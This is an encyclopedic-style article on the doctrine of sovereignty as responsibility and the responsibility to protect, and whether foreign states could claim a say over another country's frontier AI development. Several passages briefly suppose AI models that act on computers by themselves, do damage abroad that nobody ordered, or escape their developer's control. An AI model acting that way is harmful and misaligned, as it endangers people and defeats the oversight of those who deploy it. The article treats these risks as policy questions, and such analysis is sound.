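# Sovereignty as responsibility and outside claims over frontier AI development

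## What does it mean to call sovereignty a responsibility?

Sovereignty as responsibility is the doctrine in international relations and international law that a state's authority over its territory carries duties as well as rights. Under this doctrine, when a government gravely fails in those duties, outsiders have a legitimate concern with what happens inside its borders. The South Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng and four co-authors made it the title of a 1996 book about conflict in Africa. An international commission built its 2001 proposal for stopping mass atrocities, the responsibility to protect, on the same idea, and the member states of the United Nations endorsed a narrower version in 2005. All three texts dealt chiefly with people in danger from their own governments, or from wars their governments could not stop. Other writers have since tried to extend the doctrine to dangers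 that cross borders, including weapons of mass destruction. Very capable artificial intelligence again raises the question of whether a state's sovereignty obliges it to answer to people everywhere if it hosts work that could endanger them.

### Sovereignty as control

The older view, sovereignty as control, gives a state exclusive authority within its borders and is symbolized by the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. The legal philosopher David Luban divides it into a domestic rule, that a state's own people may not resist it, and an international rule, that other states may not intervene in it. Neither rule requires the state to govern well. Luban's *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018) illustrates this with a 1928 arbitration in which the United States and the Netherlands both claimed Palmas, a tiny island between the Philippines and Indonesia. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded it to the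 Dutch because they had exercised effective control there, by which he meant that they had effectively protected foreign interests. The wishes of the 750 islanders played no part in the decision.

Two rules in the UN Charter support this view. The first, sovereign equality, is in Article 2.1 and makes all member states equal in law, whatever their size or wealth. The second, non-intervention, forbids interference in another state's internal affairs. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the twelve-member International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which Canada set up, traces this norm to Article 2.7. The report treats the rules as a bargain in which each state has exclusive jurisdiction at home and in return has a duty to stay out of every other state's affairs. If others break that duty, the victim may defend its territory and independence.

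The states that came out of colonial rule have defended these rules more firmly than anyone. The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 189 in 2001, and for a new country a seat there was the final symbol of independence. The Commission gives two reasons why these states value sovereignty so highly. First, power and resources are so unequal that sovereignty is the best protection many states have, and for some it seems to be the only one. Second, sovereignty is a recognition of a people's equal worth and of its right to shape its own future. A powerful neighbour's guarantee of safety would replace the protection but not the recognition, which is why outside offers of protection have so often been unwelcome.

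Still, the Commission reported that nobody at its consultations, including sovereignty's strongest supporters, claimed that a state may do whatever it wants to its own people. It held these consultations in a dozen cities, from Beijing and Cairo to Maputo and Santiago. Participants disagreed about what follows when a state mistreats its people.

### From control to responsibility

The idea grew out of work on internally displaced people, who have fled their homes without leaving their country. They remain under the authority of a government that may have driven them from their homes and can cite sovereignty to refuse aid. Forced Migration Review reports that an architect of the responsibility to protect credits Roberta Cohen, who worked on displacement at the Refugee Policy Group, with first stating, in 1991, that sovereignty carries a responsibility to protect citizens. Deng became the UN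 Secretary-General's representative on displaced people in 1992, and in his first report he wrote that no government can legitimately invoke sovereignty to starve people deliberately.

In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) turned this into a general account. They argued that sovereignty is a responsibility for which the state must answer to constituencies at home and abroad, and that it can no longer count as protection against interference. They still wanted to keep the concept. Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, quotes their view that the notion "must be put to work and reaffirmed" until someone finds a replacement.

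Mares reads the book as the product of Deng's decades of work as a legal anthropologist on the legacy of colonial rule in Sudan. New governments had inherited centralised power and a habit of ruling through ethnic identity, and they used strict sovereignty to keep both. Deng's remedy was to build states that could settle conflicts over power and ethnic identity politically, with help from neighbours and regional bodies. Armed intervention was not a primary aim. In an essay on his UN mandate, Deng described his approach as framing sovereignty positively, as a state's responsibility for its citizens, with international cooperation if needed.

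The 1996 idea provides a strong principle of accountability but very little about enforcement, and the people closest to the doctrine agree on this gap. Gareth Evans, who co-chaired the 2001 commission, credits Deng and Cohen with an important contribution but objects in *The Birth of R2P* (Evans 2026) that they did not address at all what outsiders may do when a state manifestly fails. Deng draws the same contrast with more regret in *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?*, written with Maiwen Ngalueth. He says his own framework was meant mainly to strengthen states, while the responsibility to protect moved the emphasis to the international community and so revived post-colonial fears for sovereign equality.

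Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, put the idea to governments in September 1999. The Security Council had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda five years earlier, and that spring NATO had gone to war over Kosovo without the Council's authority. In *Two concepts of sovereignty*, Annan (1999) described an "individual sovereignty" alongside state sovereignty, meaning each person's fundamental freedom, and read the UN Charter as protecting human beings, not those who abuse them. Two days later he took the argument to the General Assembly, telling delegates that "the state is now widely understood to be the servant of its people" (UN General Assembly, *4th plenary meeting*, 1999).

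Annan expected distrust in some quarters, and Luban describes the reception as chilly. On the same day, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the Algerian president and then chair of the Organization of African Unity, described sovereignty as a final defence in an unequal world, according to the United Nations (1999) summary of his speech. Naming two sovereignties also left open which takes precedence when they conflict, and Evans recalls that Annan later acknowledged he had only restated the problem.

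The Commission tried to get round this by keeping one concept of sovereignty and redescribing what it contains. Paragraph 2.14 argues from consent: a state that signs the Charter voluntarily accepts the responsibilities of membership, and other states welcome it as a responsible member in return. The state does not transfer or lose any sovereignty, but its sovereignty is now described as responsibility rather than control, "in both internal functions and external duties". This appeals to a wary government because the duty comes from its own signature and not from a stronger state's opinion of it. However, a signature binds a state only to what it agreed to, and nobody in 1945 agreed to anything about technologies that did not exist.

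Paragraph 2.15 then lists three things that the new description implies:

- State authorities are responsible for protecting the safety and lives of citizens and for promoting their welfare.
- National political authorities are responsible to their citizens, and to the international community through the UN.
- The agents of the state are responsible for their actions, and must account for what they omit as well as for what they do.

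Whom a state is responsible *for*, meaning whom it must look after, is easily confused with whom it is responsible *to*, meaning who may question it. The Commission names only citizens as people the state must look after. It includes foreigners among those who may question the state, though only collectively and through the UN. The paragraph therefore lets outsiders ask how a government treats its own people, but it does not yet include a duty to care for the outsiders themselves. The clause on omissions matters a good deal for technology, because a government is usually involved in a dangerous private project through what it permits or fails to check.

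### The inward and the outward duty

A state's inward duty is what it owes the people in its own territory, and its outward duty is what it owes other states and the people in them. The literature on atrocities covers the inward duty at length but the outward duty much less, though any foreign claim over artificial intelligence would have to rest mostly on the outward duty.

In paragraph 1.35, the Commission calls sovereignty a dual responsibility: internally, to respect the dignity and basic rights of everyone in the state, and externally, "to respect the sovereignty of other states". The external responsibility restates the old norm of non-intervention and falls short of a duty to protect foreigners from harm. If a government tolerates a gang of hackers who shut down hospitals in another country, but sends no troops and gives no orders, it can say that it has respected that country's sovereignty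 on the plain wording of 1.35. Respect could reasonably be read to include keeping one's territory from becoming a source of injury to others, but that reading needs an argument that the paragraph does not supply.

Elsewhere the commissioners went further, writing that a "residual responsibility" passes to the broader community of states when a state is unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is itself attacking them. Under paragraph 2.31, this responsibility also applies when people living outside a state are "directly threatened by actions taking place there". The threat to outsiders is sufficient by itself, even if the state has wronged no one at home. But the sentence gives the responsibility to the community of states and imposes no duty on the state where the threat originates, and the commissioners do not say how direct a threat must be.

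The foreword to *The Responsibility to Protect* also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on its framework. The report was nearly finished when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, and the foreword warns readers not to confuse its framework, for people at risk in *other* states, with the one a state needs when attackers strike people in its own territory. It calls the two situations fundamentally different and notes that the UN Charter already provides for the second through the right of self-defence. A foreigner who fears another country's AI project is closer to the second situation, since their own life is at stake. But a risk from careless development is not an armed attack, so neither framework fully fits the case.

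Later theorists have proposed a more demanding duty to outsiders. Luban argues that sovereigns should take outsiders' interests into account and cooperate against threats that no state can manage alone. He calls this responsibility to humanity.

### What a failing state loses

"Conditional sovereignty" is often used as another name for the same doctrine. Luban thinks the two are subtly different, though he treats them together for his own purposes. Conditional sovereignty still starts from control but adds conditions, and a state keeps its full protection against interference only while it meets them. Sovereignty as responsibility makes duties part of what sovereignty is, much as a treasurer's authority over a club's money never included a power to pocket it.

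A licence-holder who breaks the terms has a licence to forfeit, so someone must decide that a breach has occurred and how much to take away, whereas a treasurer who steals has exceeded an authority that was always limited, and those who stop the theft take away nothing the treasurer was entitled to. Likewise, on Luban's reading of the 2001 report, outside intervention does not violate the sovereignty of a state that will not or cannot protect its people. The Commission itself uses both kinds of language, saying that sovereignty is not diluted but also that the principle of non-intervention "yields" when a population suffers serious harm.

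On both views, a failing state is still a state. Luban points to the Montevideo Convention of 1933, whose tests of statehood are a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The government does not have to be a good one. Setting the tests this low is practical, because other countries have to conduct diplomacy with despots too. But recognising a despotism as a state does not mean accepting that its government has a right to behave despotically.

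The UN Charter protects every state from military aggression, even despotisms, so a state's failure to meet its responsibilities "does not license a free-for-all for invaders", in Luban's words. But the government can no longer invoke sovereignty against lesser forms of pressure, such as "outcasting", in which other states shut it out because of its conduct. Military action for human protection is a separate matter, which the Commission reserved for extreme cases and subjected to its own tests.

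### Frontier AI and the range of outside claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing and running software. Frontier AI might endanger people abroad because it crosses borders easily. Users in other countries can reach a model over the internet, and once a thief or the developer has spread copies of its weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably recall them. In 2018 Luban counted among the threats that cross borders hacking tools that could disable hospitals and power grids, and biological weapons against food crops, the science for which was already available to private groups. A sufficiently capable model might give more people access to such weapons and tools, and a model that acts on computers by itself might do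 damage abroad that nobody ordered. The evidence for how likely these harms are has to be weighed separately. If they did happen, many of the victims would have had no vote in the country where the developer worked and no regulator there to complain to.

An outside claim is any demand that foreigners make on a state about its conduct. Such claims differ enormously in what they ask, and in rising order they run as follows:

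1. **Information:** outsiders ask what is going on.
2. **Explanation:** they ask the government to give its reasons.
3. **Consultation:** they ask for a hearing before it decides.
4. **Inspection:** they ask to check the facts for themselves, or through a body they trust.
5. **Agreed limits:** they ask the state to bind itself not to do certain things.
6. **Sanctions:** they impose costs, such as an embargo, until its conduct changes.
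7. **Force:** they stop the conduct by military means.

Only the last two can work without the state's consent. A government can refuse to admit inspectors to a laboratory or to sign a treaty, but it cannot decline an embargo. The Commission drew a similar line. It defined intervention as action against a state or its leaders, without their consent, for purposes that the interveners describe as humanitarian or protective, and it counted both sanctions and the criminal prosecution of leaders as coercive steps short of war. Annan preferred a much wider definition. According to the record of the UN General Assembly, he wanted "intervention" to cover everything from the most peaceful measures to the most coercive, because steps far less perilous than the bombing of Yugoslavia could deal with many crises that the world was ignoring.

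"Intervention" has no settled meaning. The Commission found that some people count any pressure on a state as intervention, including the conditions that international lenders attach to their support, so a request for inspection would qualify if a loan depended on the answer. Others use the word only for military force, which excludes even a total embargo.

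## What did states accept, and does it cover dangerous technologies?

*The Responsibility to Protect*, published by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty in December 2001, did not bind any state. It came out three months after the attacks on New York and Washington, when foreign ministries were preoccupied with terrorism, and Evans recalls that it seemed likely to go unnoticed. The version that states endorsed in 2005 left out most of the wording that might have applied to a dangerous technology.

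### From the Commission to the World Summit

In 2003 Annan appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, whose sixteen members were to draw up proposals for the UN's sixtieth-anniversary summit. Evans sat on the Panel and made the responsibility to protect his priority. In paragraph 203 of its 2004 report, the Panel endorsed an "emerging norm" of collective responsibility, which the Security Council could exercise by authorising military intervention as a last resort. The norm applied to genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, and serious violations of humanitarian law that governments had proved "powerless or unwilling to prevent". The Commission had written of large-scale loss of life, which can happen without deliberate killing, but the Panel's wording already left little room for accidents.

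Qian Qichen, a former Chinese foreign minister, was one of the Panel's sixteen members. Evans describes Chinese officials touching Qian's sleeve during the discussions, visibly worried by the suggestion that events inside a state might concern other states. Qian stayed silent, and the Panel took his silence as assent. Evans thinks the doctrine could not have survived without that assent. He leans towards thinking Qian chose to stay silent, but he is still not certain that Qian was paying attention. In a June 2005 position paper on UN reform, the Chinese government accepted that each state has the primary responsibility for its own population, and urged caution in judging whether a government was able and willing to meet that responsibility.

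At the World Summit in September 2005, a small group of developing countries, joined by Russia, resisted the responsibility to protect almost to the end. According to Evans, the sub-Saharan African states, led by South Africa, did most to win the argument, telling other developing countries that they thought indifference to mass atrocities was a greater sin than intervention. The governments then unanimously adopted paragraphs 138 and 139 of the Summit's Outcome Document.

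Paragraph 138 makes each state responsible for protecting "its populations" against four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. "Populations" is wider than the Commission's "citizens" because it includes refugees and migrants, but it does not include people abroad. Paragraph 139 gives the international community a responsibility to help by peaceful means. The governments promised less on force, declaring themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their populations from the four crimes.

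| | Commission, 2001 | High-level Panel, 2004 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Large-scale loss of life through state action, neglect, inability or collapse; large-scale ethnic cleansing | Genocide and other large-scale killing; ethnic cleansing; serious violations of humanitarian law | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity |
| Failure that lets outsiders act | State unwilling or unable | Government powerless or unwilling | Authorities manifestly failing, and peaceful means inadequate |
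| Who authorises force | Security Council, with fallbacks if it fails to act | Security Council | Security Council |
| Tests before using force | Six criteria | Five criteria | None |

Annan had asked the Security Council to adopt criteria for the use of force, but few of its permanent members wanted them. The United States held that the Council should decide on measures case by case. China and Russia worried that governments would cite agreed criteria to justify acting without the Council. The Summit adopted neither the criteria nor the "duty to prevent", a parallel proposal about weapons of mass destruction that Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter had published in 2004.

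Evans regards the criteria as the most important loss, but he rejects the complaint that the Summit fell short of the Commission's aspirations, because the critical themes all survived. That judgement is fair for massacres but much less convincing for accidents and reckless projects. The parts that mattered for those were the references to neglect and to loss of life without intent, and the governments dropped both.

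Evans also calls the Summit's drafting an almost impenetrable "dog's breakfast". In 2009 Edward Luck, the UN's first special adviser on the doctrine, sorted the two paragraphs into three "pillars" in a report for Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. The first is each state's responsibility to protect its own populations from the four crimes. The second is other states' responsibility to help it do so. The third is their responsibility to respond in a timely and decisive way when it manifestly fails. The pillars added no new harm to the list. When the General Assembly debated the report that July, China's delegate, Liu Zhenmin, said that the concept applied only to the four crimes and that no state should expand it.

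### The just-cause threshold and a technological catastrophe

The 2001 text is still worth reading closely because it is the widest version any official body has proposed. Suppose a company is testing an AI system that can run laboratory equipment and industrial controls with little supervision. The company's engineers have warned that the tests could cause mass deaths in the host country, whose government has no inspectors with the power to stop them.

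In paragraph 4.19, the Commission set the just-cause threshold, the level of harm at which military intervention can be considered. The harm must be either ethnic cleansing or large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended", so a well-founded fear of deaths can be enough. Genocidal intent is not required. The deaths may result from deliberate state action, "state neglect or inability to act", or the collapse of the state. If the engineers are right, the example easily fits this wording, since ignoring the warnings would be neglect and lacking the staff to understand them would be inability to act. The Commission declined to put a figure on "large scale", expecting little disagreement in practice.

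It makes no difference if a private company is doing the work. Paragraph 4.20 lists situations that would typically qualify, including large-scale loss of life "whether or not involving state action", and in 4.22 the commissioners saw no basic moral difference between state and non-state actors who put people at risk. The list also includes overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes, if significant loss of life is occurring or threatened and the state is unwilling or unable to cope or call for help. People would ordinarily call a radiation leak an environmental catastrophe, but not a midwinter power grid failure, even though it could kill as many people. The grid failure might still qualify under the general wording of 4.19, since 4.20 lists only typical cases.

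One could object that all this goes beyond the Commission's purpose. The report's core principles refer to a population suffering harm from "internal war, insurgency, repression or state failure", and under paragraph 4.32 the criteria are for circumstances in which violence inside a state menaces all peoples. A laboratory accident in a peaceful, functioning country is none of these things, unless "state failure" is stretched to mean any serious failure of regulation. The commissioners had Rwanda and Srebrenica in mind. Their wording covers more than such cases, and the inclusion of natural disasters shows that at least some of this breadth was deliberate, but it would be wrong to claim that they meant to authorise force against a badly regulated industry.

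Timing is a harder problem. In 1984, gas from a pesticide factory at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, many of them within days. Foreign doctors could have treated survivors, but only action before the leak would have saved most of the dead. The same would hold for a fast-moving accident with an AI system, so the case for outside action depends on acting early. In paragraph 4.21, the commissioners accepted anticipatory military action on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", because they thought it morally untenable to make outsiders wait for a genocide to begin.

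Clear evidence is a hard standard to meet when the feared event has never happened. Militias, weapons deliveries and broadcasts calling for murder may precede a massacre, but the only warning of an AI accident might be test results, which the company holds and experts read differently. The Commission knew that evidence would be difficult to establish even for massacres, because the parties to a conflict produce competing facts to mislead outsiders. It hoped for reports from a universally respected, impartial source, but the obvious candidate, the International Committee of the Red Cross, refused the role. It fell back on reports by UN agencies and other credible organisations and, where time allowed, a fact-finding mission from the Security Council or the Secretary-General. Such a mission could interview refugees at a border, but it would learn little about an AI system unless the developer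 or the government gave it access.

In paragraph 4.23 the commissioners made no distinction between harm that stays inside a state and harm that spreads. They meant this to help victims of purely domestic atrocities, who would not have to show that neighbouring countries were suffering too. Oddly, for AI this means that the risk of damage reaching other countries, which is what most alarms foreigners, adds nothing to the case under the just-cause threshold. The 2001 text covers a dangerous AI programme through the host state's duty to its own people, whom the programme endangers, so outsiders who relied on the text would be acting to protect that country's residents. The Commission separately mentioned a residual responsibility towards people "directly threatened" from abroad, which might have provided a second basis for covering such a programme, but did not include it in the threshold.

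Some AI dangers fall outside the threshold. In paragraph 4.25 the commissioners excluded human rights violations short of killing or ethnic cleansing, such as the systematic imprisonment of political opponents. A government that used AI to watch and jail its critics could therefore face sanctions but not, on this ground, an invasion. In 4.27, as in the foreword, they left terrorist attacks to existing law: self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and the Security Council's general powers under Chapter VII. If terrorists used a stolen AI model to attack a foreign city, the injured state would have to rely on those provisions rather than the responsibility to protect.

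### The other five tests

A proposal for military action has to satisfy all six criteria, of which just cause is one. Another is right authority, which the Commission treated as the question of who may decide. Anyone proposing an intervention must first ask the Security Council, and the Commission considered alternatives only for cases where the Council rejects the request or fails to deal with it in a reasonable time.

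Right intention means that the main purpose must be to halt or avert human suffering. The commissioners accepted that a government may also want to avoid an influx of refugees, and that its voters may insist on some national interest before they risk soldiers. But a foreign government that attacked an AI laboratory chiefly out of fear for its own cities would find this requirement hard to satisfy. One sign of right intention, according to the Commission, is support from the people whom the intervention is supposed to help. People under attack from their own army may well want outside help, but voters who are proud of their country's AI industry and think its critics alarmist probably would not.

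The last resort criterion requires outsiders to have explored every peaceful option. They need not have tried an option if they have reasonable grounds to think it would have failed. With a regulatory failure, there would usually be many peaceful options left, including technical help for a government that lacks inspectors. The proportional means criterion limits the scale, length and intensity of the operation to the minimum needed for its protective aim. It also limits the effect on the target's political system to what is strictly necessary.

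Under the criterion of reasonable prospects, military action must have a fair chance of success, and its consequences must not be worse than those of doing nothing. The Commission concluded in paragraph 4.42 that this would probably rule out action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if every other condition were met, because a major war would be hard to avoid. It said the same of other major powers. The companies with the most capable AI models are concentrated in the United States and China, both permanent members, so this criterion would almost certainly forbid force against either country, whatever just cause might cover. The Commission responded to the charge of double standards by arguing that being unable to intervene in every justified case is no reason to reject intervention altogether. It also noted that sanctions and other pressure remain possible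 against a major power.

All of this concerns the use of force. For political, economic and judicial measures, the commissioners wrote only that "the barrier can be set lower", without saying how low. The just-cause threshold is therefore not the test for every outside claim. Somebody asking a government for information about an AI project, for example, does not have to meet it.

### What the 2005 text closes

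The Summit limited the inward duty to four crimes, which leaves little room to apply it to dangerous technologies. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes take place in armed conflict. Ethnic cleansing, which no treaty defines, means driving a group out of an area. Crimes against humanity are a better fit because they require neither a war nor a targeted group, but the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines them as acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, by people who know of the attack. Neither the company in the example nor the government that fails to inspect it is attacking anyone.

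Under the Court's rules on the elements of crimes, a state may in exceptional circumstances pursue a policy of attacking civilians by deliberately failing to act, if it does so to encourage the attack. But the rules forbid inferring such a policy solely from the absence of government action. The law that defines the 2005 crimes is therefore narrower on this point than the 2001 text, under which a government's neglect could help to justify intervention.

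Deliberate misuse is still covered. Selecting members of a minority for murder would be genocide or a crime against humanity, whether a government did it with or without AI. A government's conduct after an accident might also qualify. If officials sealed off a contaminated region and knowingly left its inhabitants to die, they might be committing a crime against humanity even if no crime caused the accident. Governments and UN officials argued over a similar case in 2008.

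### Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis struck the Irrawaddy delta in Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government delayed visas for foreign aid workers and kept most of them out of the delta, while French, British and American naval ships waited offshore with supplies. On 7 May Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister and a co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières, proposed that the Security Council invoke the responsibility to protect and authorise the delivery of aid without the government's consent.

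Kouchner had a strong case under the Commission's wording, at least on just cause, because this was an overwhelming natural catastrophe and the government could not cope and would not let others help. But states had not adopted that wording. China, Russia, Vietnam and South Africa, all then members of the Council, opposed taking the matter up, and China compared the cyclone to other natural disasters that were not matters for the Council. John Sawers, the British ambassador to the UN, said the doctrine did not cover natural disasters. The UN's humanitarian chief, John Holmes, thought confrontation would not help to get aid in, and Luck judged that applying the doctrine would be a misuse of it.

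Evans's own commission had put natural catastrophes on its list, but he did not rely on that. Writing in the *Guardian* that May, he warned that support in the global South would evaporate if people thought the doctrine reached beyond mass atrocities. He argued instead that the generals' obstruction might itself amount to a crime against humanity, which would bring the case within the 2005 text. This is much harder to show than a failure to cope, because it requires evidence about what the generals knew and intended, when survivors needed clean water within days.

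Aid eventually got through with the government's consent. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Myanmar belongs, offered to coordinate the relief, and after Ban visited in late May, Myanmar's leader, Than Shwe, agreed to admit aid workers of any nationality. It is unclear whether the threat of coercion made the regional offer more attractive to the generals, as Kouchner's supporters could argue, or fed their fear of invasion and delayed the relief, as his critics could.

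Two months later, in Berlin, Ban described the UN's conception of the doctrine as "narrow but deep". It covered only the four crimes, but it called on states and the UN to use every means of prevention and protection they had against them. His 2009 report argued that adding climate change, HIV/AIDS or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 consensus and stretch the concept until it was of no practical use. This was a practical argument, not a claim that cyclone victims deserve less protection than massacre victims, and the report left member states free to widen the scope. The argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because states that refused to include a disaster that had visibly killed tens of thousands of people are unlikely to include one that has not happened and that experts dispute.

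### Where the doctrine stands in 2025 and 2026

Most states that speak about the doctrine at the UN still support it, but some of the most powerful do not. In 2026 Evans called it the only approach that seemed even remotely capable of producing global agreement on mass atrocities, but admitted that practice still falls short of what was hoped. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the doctrine an "unfulfilled promise" in June 2025. His report for its twentieth anniversary credited it with successful mediation in Kenya and The Gambia, according to Global Issues' *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025). In Syria and Myanmar, however, vetoes in the Security Council blocked action.

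The United States attacked the doctrine in the anniversary debate on 1 July 2025. Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) quotes the American delegate calling it a dangerous concept that invites "selective, politicized action" and saying the United States would not subordinate its sovereignty to "shifting international norms". He still urged each state to meet the inward duty of protecting its own population from atrocities, and the American statement cited China's treatment of the Uyghurs, military rule in Myanmar and the war in Sudan as cases where some governments must do more. The United States refused a collective say over how it meets its own responsibilities. Russia rejected the doctrine as an instrument of Western interference and cited the NATO campaign in Libya in 2011.

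China was silent in 2004 but has since been openly opposed in at least one vote. In May 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to put the doctrine on its agenda every year. China and Russia voted against, and the United States, under a different administration, voted in favour. China had joined the unanimous Security Council resolution that reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139 in 2006, so it is on record as accepting the 2005 text. In 2009 it objected to anything beyond that text, and extending the doctrine to AI would go beyond it.

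Attendance at the debates is respectable. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025) counts 58 states and the European Union, speaking for 99 countries. The Centre's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts 50 states and two regional organisations, speaking for 89 countries, in July 2026, and reports that the overwhelming majority reaffirmed the two paragraphs of 2005. Myanmar's delegate, who represents opponents of the generals who seized power in 2021, addressed each of the three pillars and asked for a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII.

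Cuba had the most developed objection. The United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* reports its delegate's argument that nobody has settled who decides when the doctrine applies. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of that morning, he also complains that others were attaching labels such as "new protection challenges" without the whole Assembly's support. Nigeria's delegate wanted the doctrine to be invoked only when harm crossed a state's borders, a restriction the Commission had rejected in 2001. That rule would have prevented outside intervention in many atrocities. It would also make cross-border danger, which had no weight in the just-cause threshold, a condition of any outside claim.

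AI came up in the 2026 debate, but as a tool for committing the four crimes. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, eleven speakers, on behalf of eighteen states, raised the risks of new technologies, including AI and disinformation, and four raised drones, autonomous weapons or military AI. South Korea's delegate asked UN officials for guidance on adapting early warning to atrocities that technology makes easier. Such guidance could prompt questions about a model that helps a militia find its victims, but is unlikely to prompt questions about a model that is dangerous because its developer cannot control it.

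Supporters of the doctrine insisted on its limits as firmly as opponents did. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate welcomed the Secretary-General's clarification that "atrocity crimes" means only the four crimes named in 2005, and called this scope essential to keeping the consensus. South Korea's delegate also wanted the doctrine confined to those crimes, but suggested that its preventive logic could inform a separate treaty on protecting people in disasters. In December 2024, the General Assembly decided to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2027. The treaty will build on draft articles that cover both natural and human-made disasters. The articles require the affected state's consent to outside help, but forbid it to withhold that consent arbitrarily.

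## What happened when the doctrine was extended to weapons of mass destruction?

The closest precedent for applying the doctrine to a dangerous technology is a proposal about weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) set out the proposal less than a year after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove such weapons and found no stocks of them. Lee Feinstein worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anne-Marie Slaughter was a dean at Princeton and president of the American Society of International Law. They wanted a collective alternative to the Bush administration's policy of preemption, under which one country could strike first on its own judgement, but they also wrote that the biggest problem with that policy might be that it "does not go far enough".

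### The duty to prevent

Feinstein and Slaughter began with the residual responsibility that the 2001 Commission gave to outsiders when a state fails its people. They took the purpose of that responsibility to be preventing mass killing. A ruler with a nuclear weapon could kill as many people in an instant as an army could in months of massacres, and they saw no moral difference between the two. They argued that if outsiders have a responsibility to prevent the massacres, they also have one to keep such weapons from rulers whom nobody at home can restrain. Feinstein and Slaughter called this duty a "corollary" of the responsibility to protect.

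The proposed duty follows less closely from the doctrine than a corollary should. The Commission asked whether a state was failing its own people, but a government that builds a bomb may endanger only foreigners, so the responsibility it breaches would have to be one it owes to people outside its borders. Feinstein and Slaughter wrote that UN members have responsibilities as well as rights, but did not identify the one a state breaches by acquiring a weapon. For most states, it could come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. But the proposed duty would also apply where the existing rules have a gap, and in those cases the state has made no such promise.

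The proposal has three main features. It aims to control the people who possess the weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It calls for early action, most of it well short of force. Governments would carry it out collectively, through a global or regional organisation.

Feinstein and Slaughter wanted to control "rulers without internal checks on their power", whom no force in their own society can stop, however brutal or irrational they become. They denied that they were separating good governments from bad ones, or democracies from the rest. They singled out closed societies because outsiders may learn of the danger there too late, whereas in an open society opponents at home and abroad can scrutinise a weapons programme and resist it. The NPT does not make this distinction, and so treats North Korea "as if it were Norway". To identify the dangerous regimes, they would have used criteria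 that UN bodies already document, such as the rule of law, freedom of expression and the right to organise. The duty would also cover states that sponsor terrorism and seek these weapons.

They accepted that the Security Council could already declare such a regime's weapons programme a threat to peace and act against it. Recognising a duty would add a presumption in favour of acting early, and would "shift the burden of proof from suspicious nations to suspected nations". Existing law puts the burden on the state that acts, at least when it uses force. The Carnegie Endowment's legal commentary on the Iran war (2026) explains that a state using force in self-defence bears the entire burden of justifying itself to the Security Council.

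Most of the measures they listed were peaceful. A state that wants weapons as a deterrent might accept security guarantees instead, and one that sells missile technology for hard currency might accept aid or trade. Other governments could exclude a suspect regime from civilian nuclear programmes, which had given cover to weapons work in Iraq and Iran. They could also freeze the money of its rulers and their families, intercept shipments, prosecute its leaders for past atrocities or support nonviolent opposition movements. Force might help make inspections effective, and governments might use it as a last resort against particular facilities or more widely.

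Feinstein and Slaughter ranked the bodies that could authorise force:

1. The Security Council, whose approval carries the most legitimacy.
2. The regional organisation most likely to be affected by the threat.
3. Another regional organisation with a fairly broad membership, such as NATO.
4. A coalition of willing states, or one state alone, once governments have tried the other three in good faith.

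They also admitted that the duty could not apply to every closed society with a weapons programme. To be practical, it had to be limited to cases where it would do some good, so it applied to Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not to Hu Jintao's China, "or even Mao's". They excluded Mao's China even though it was just the kind of closed society they had described and had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In *A Duty to Prevent*, a shorter version of the article, Slaughter and Feinstein said more bluntly that preventive measures are easier to take against a relatively small country than against a major power. They wrote that absolute consistency was desirable but should not stand in the way of doing some good.

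### Evans's five objections

Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the Commission, replied at a conference of Slaughter's society on 1 April 2004. In *Uneasy Bedfellows* (Evans 2004), he agreed that the NPT lets its members develop the crucial capacity for a bomb and then leave without an effective penalty, and he welcomed the emphasis on peaceful measures. But he raised five objections and thought the last was the most serious.

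Evans first objected to the focus on regimes, arguing that the rule of law is at risk when the test is what people are instead of what they do or are demonstrably likely to do. Feinstein and Slaughter have a partial answer, because the duty applies only if a regime is also seeking the weapons or already has them, which depends on its conduct. However, if two states run identical programmes, only the character of their governments decides which of them faces special measures. Feinstein and Slaughter compared their scheme to gun control, which places tighter limits on people with criminal records. That comparison supports Evans more than it supports them, because a criminal record lists what a person has done.

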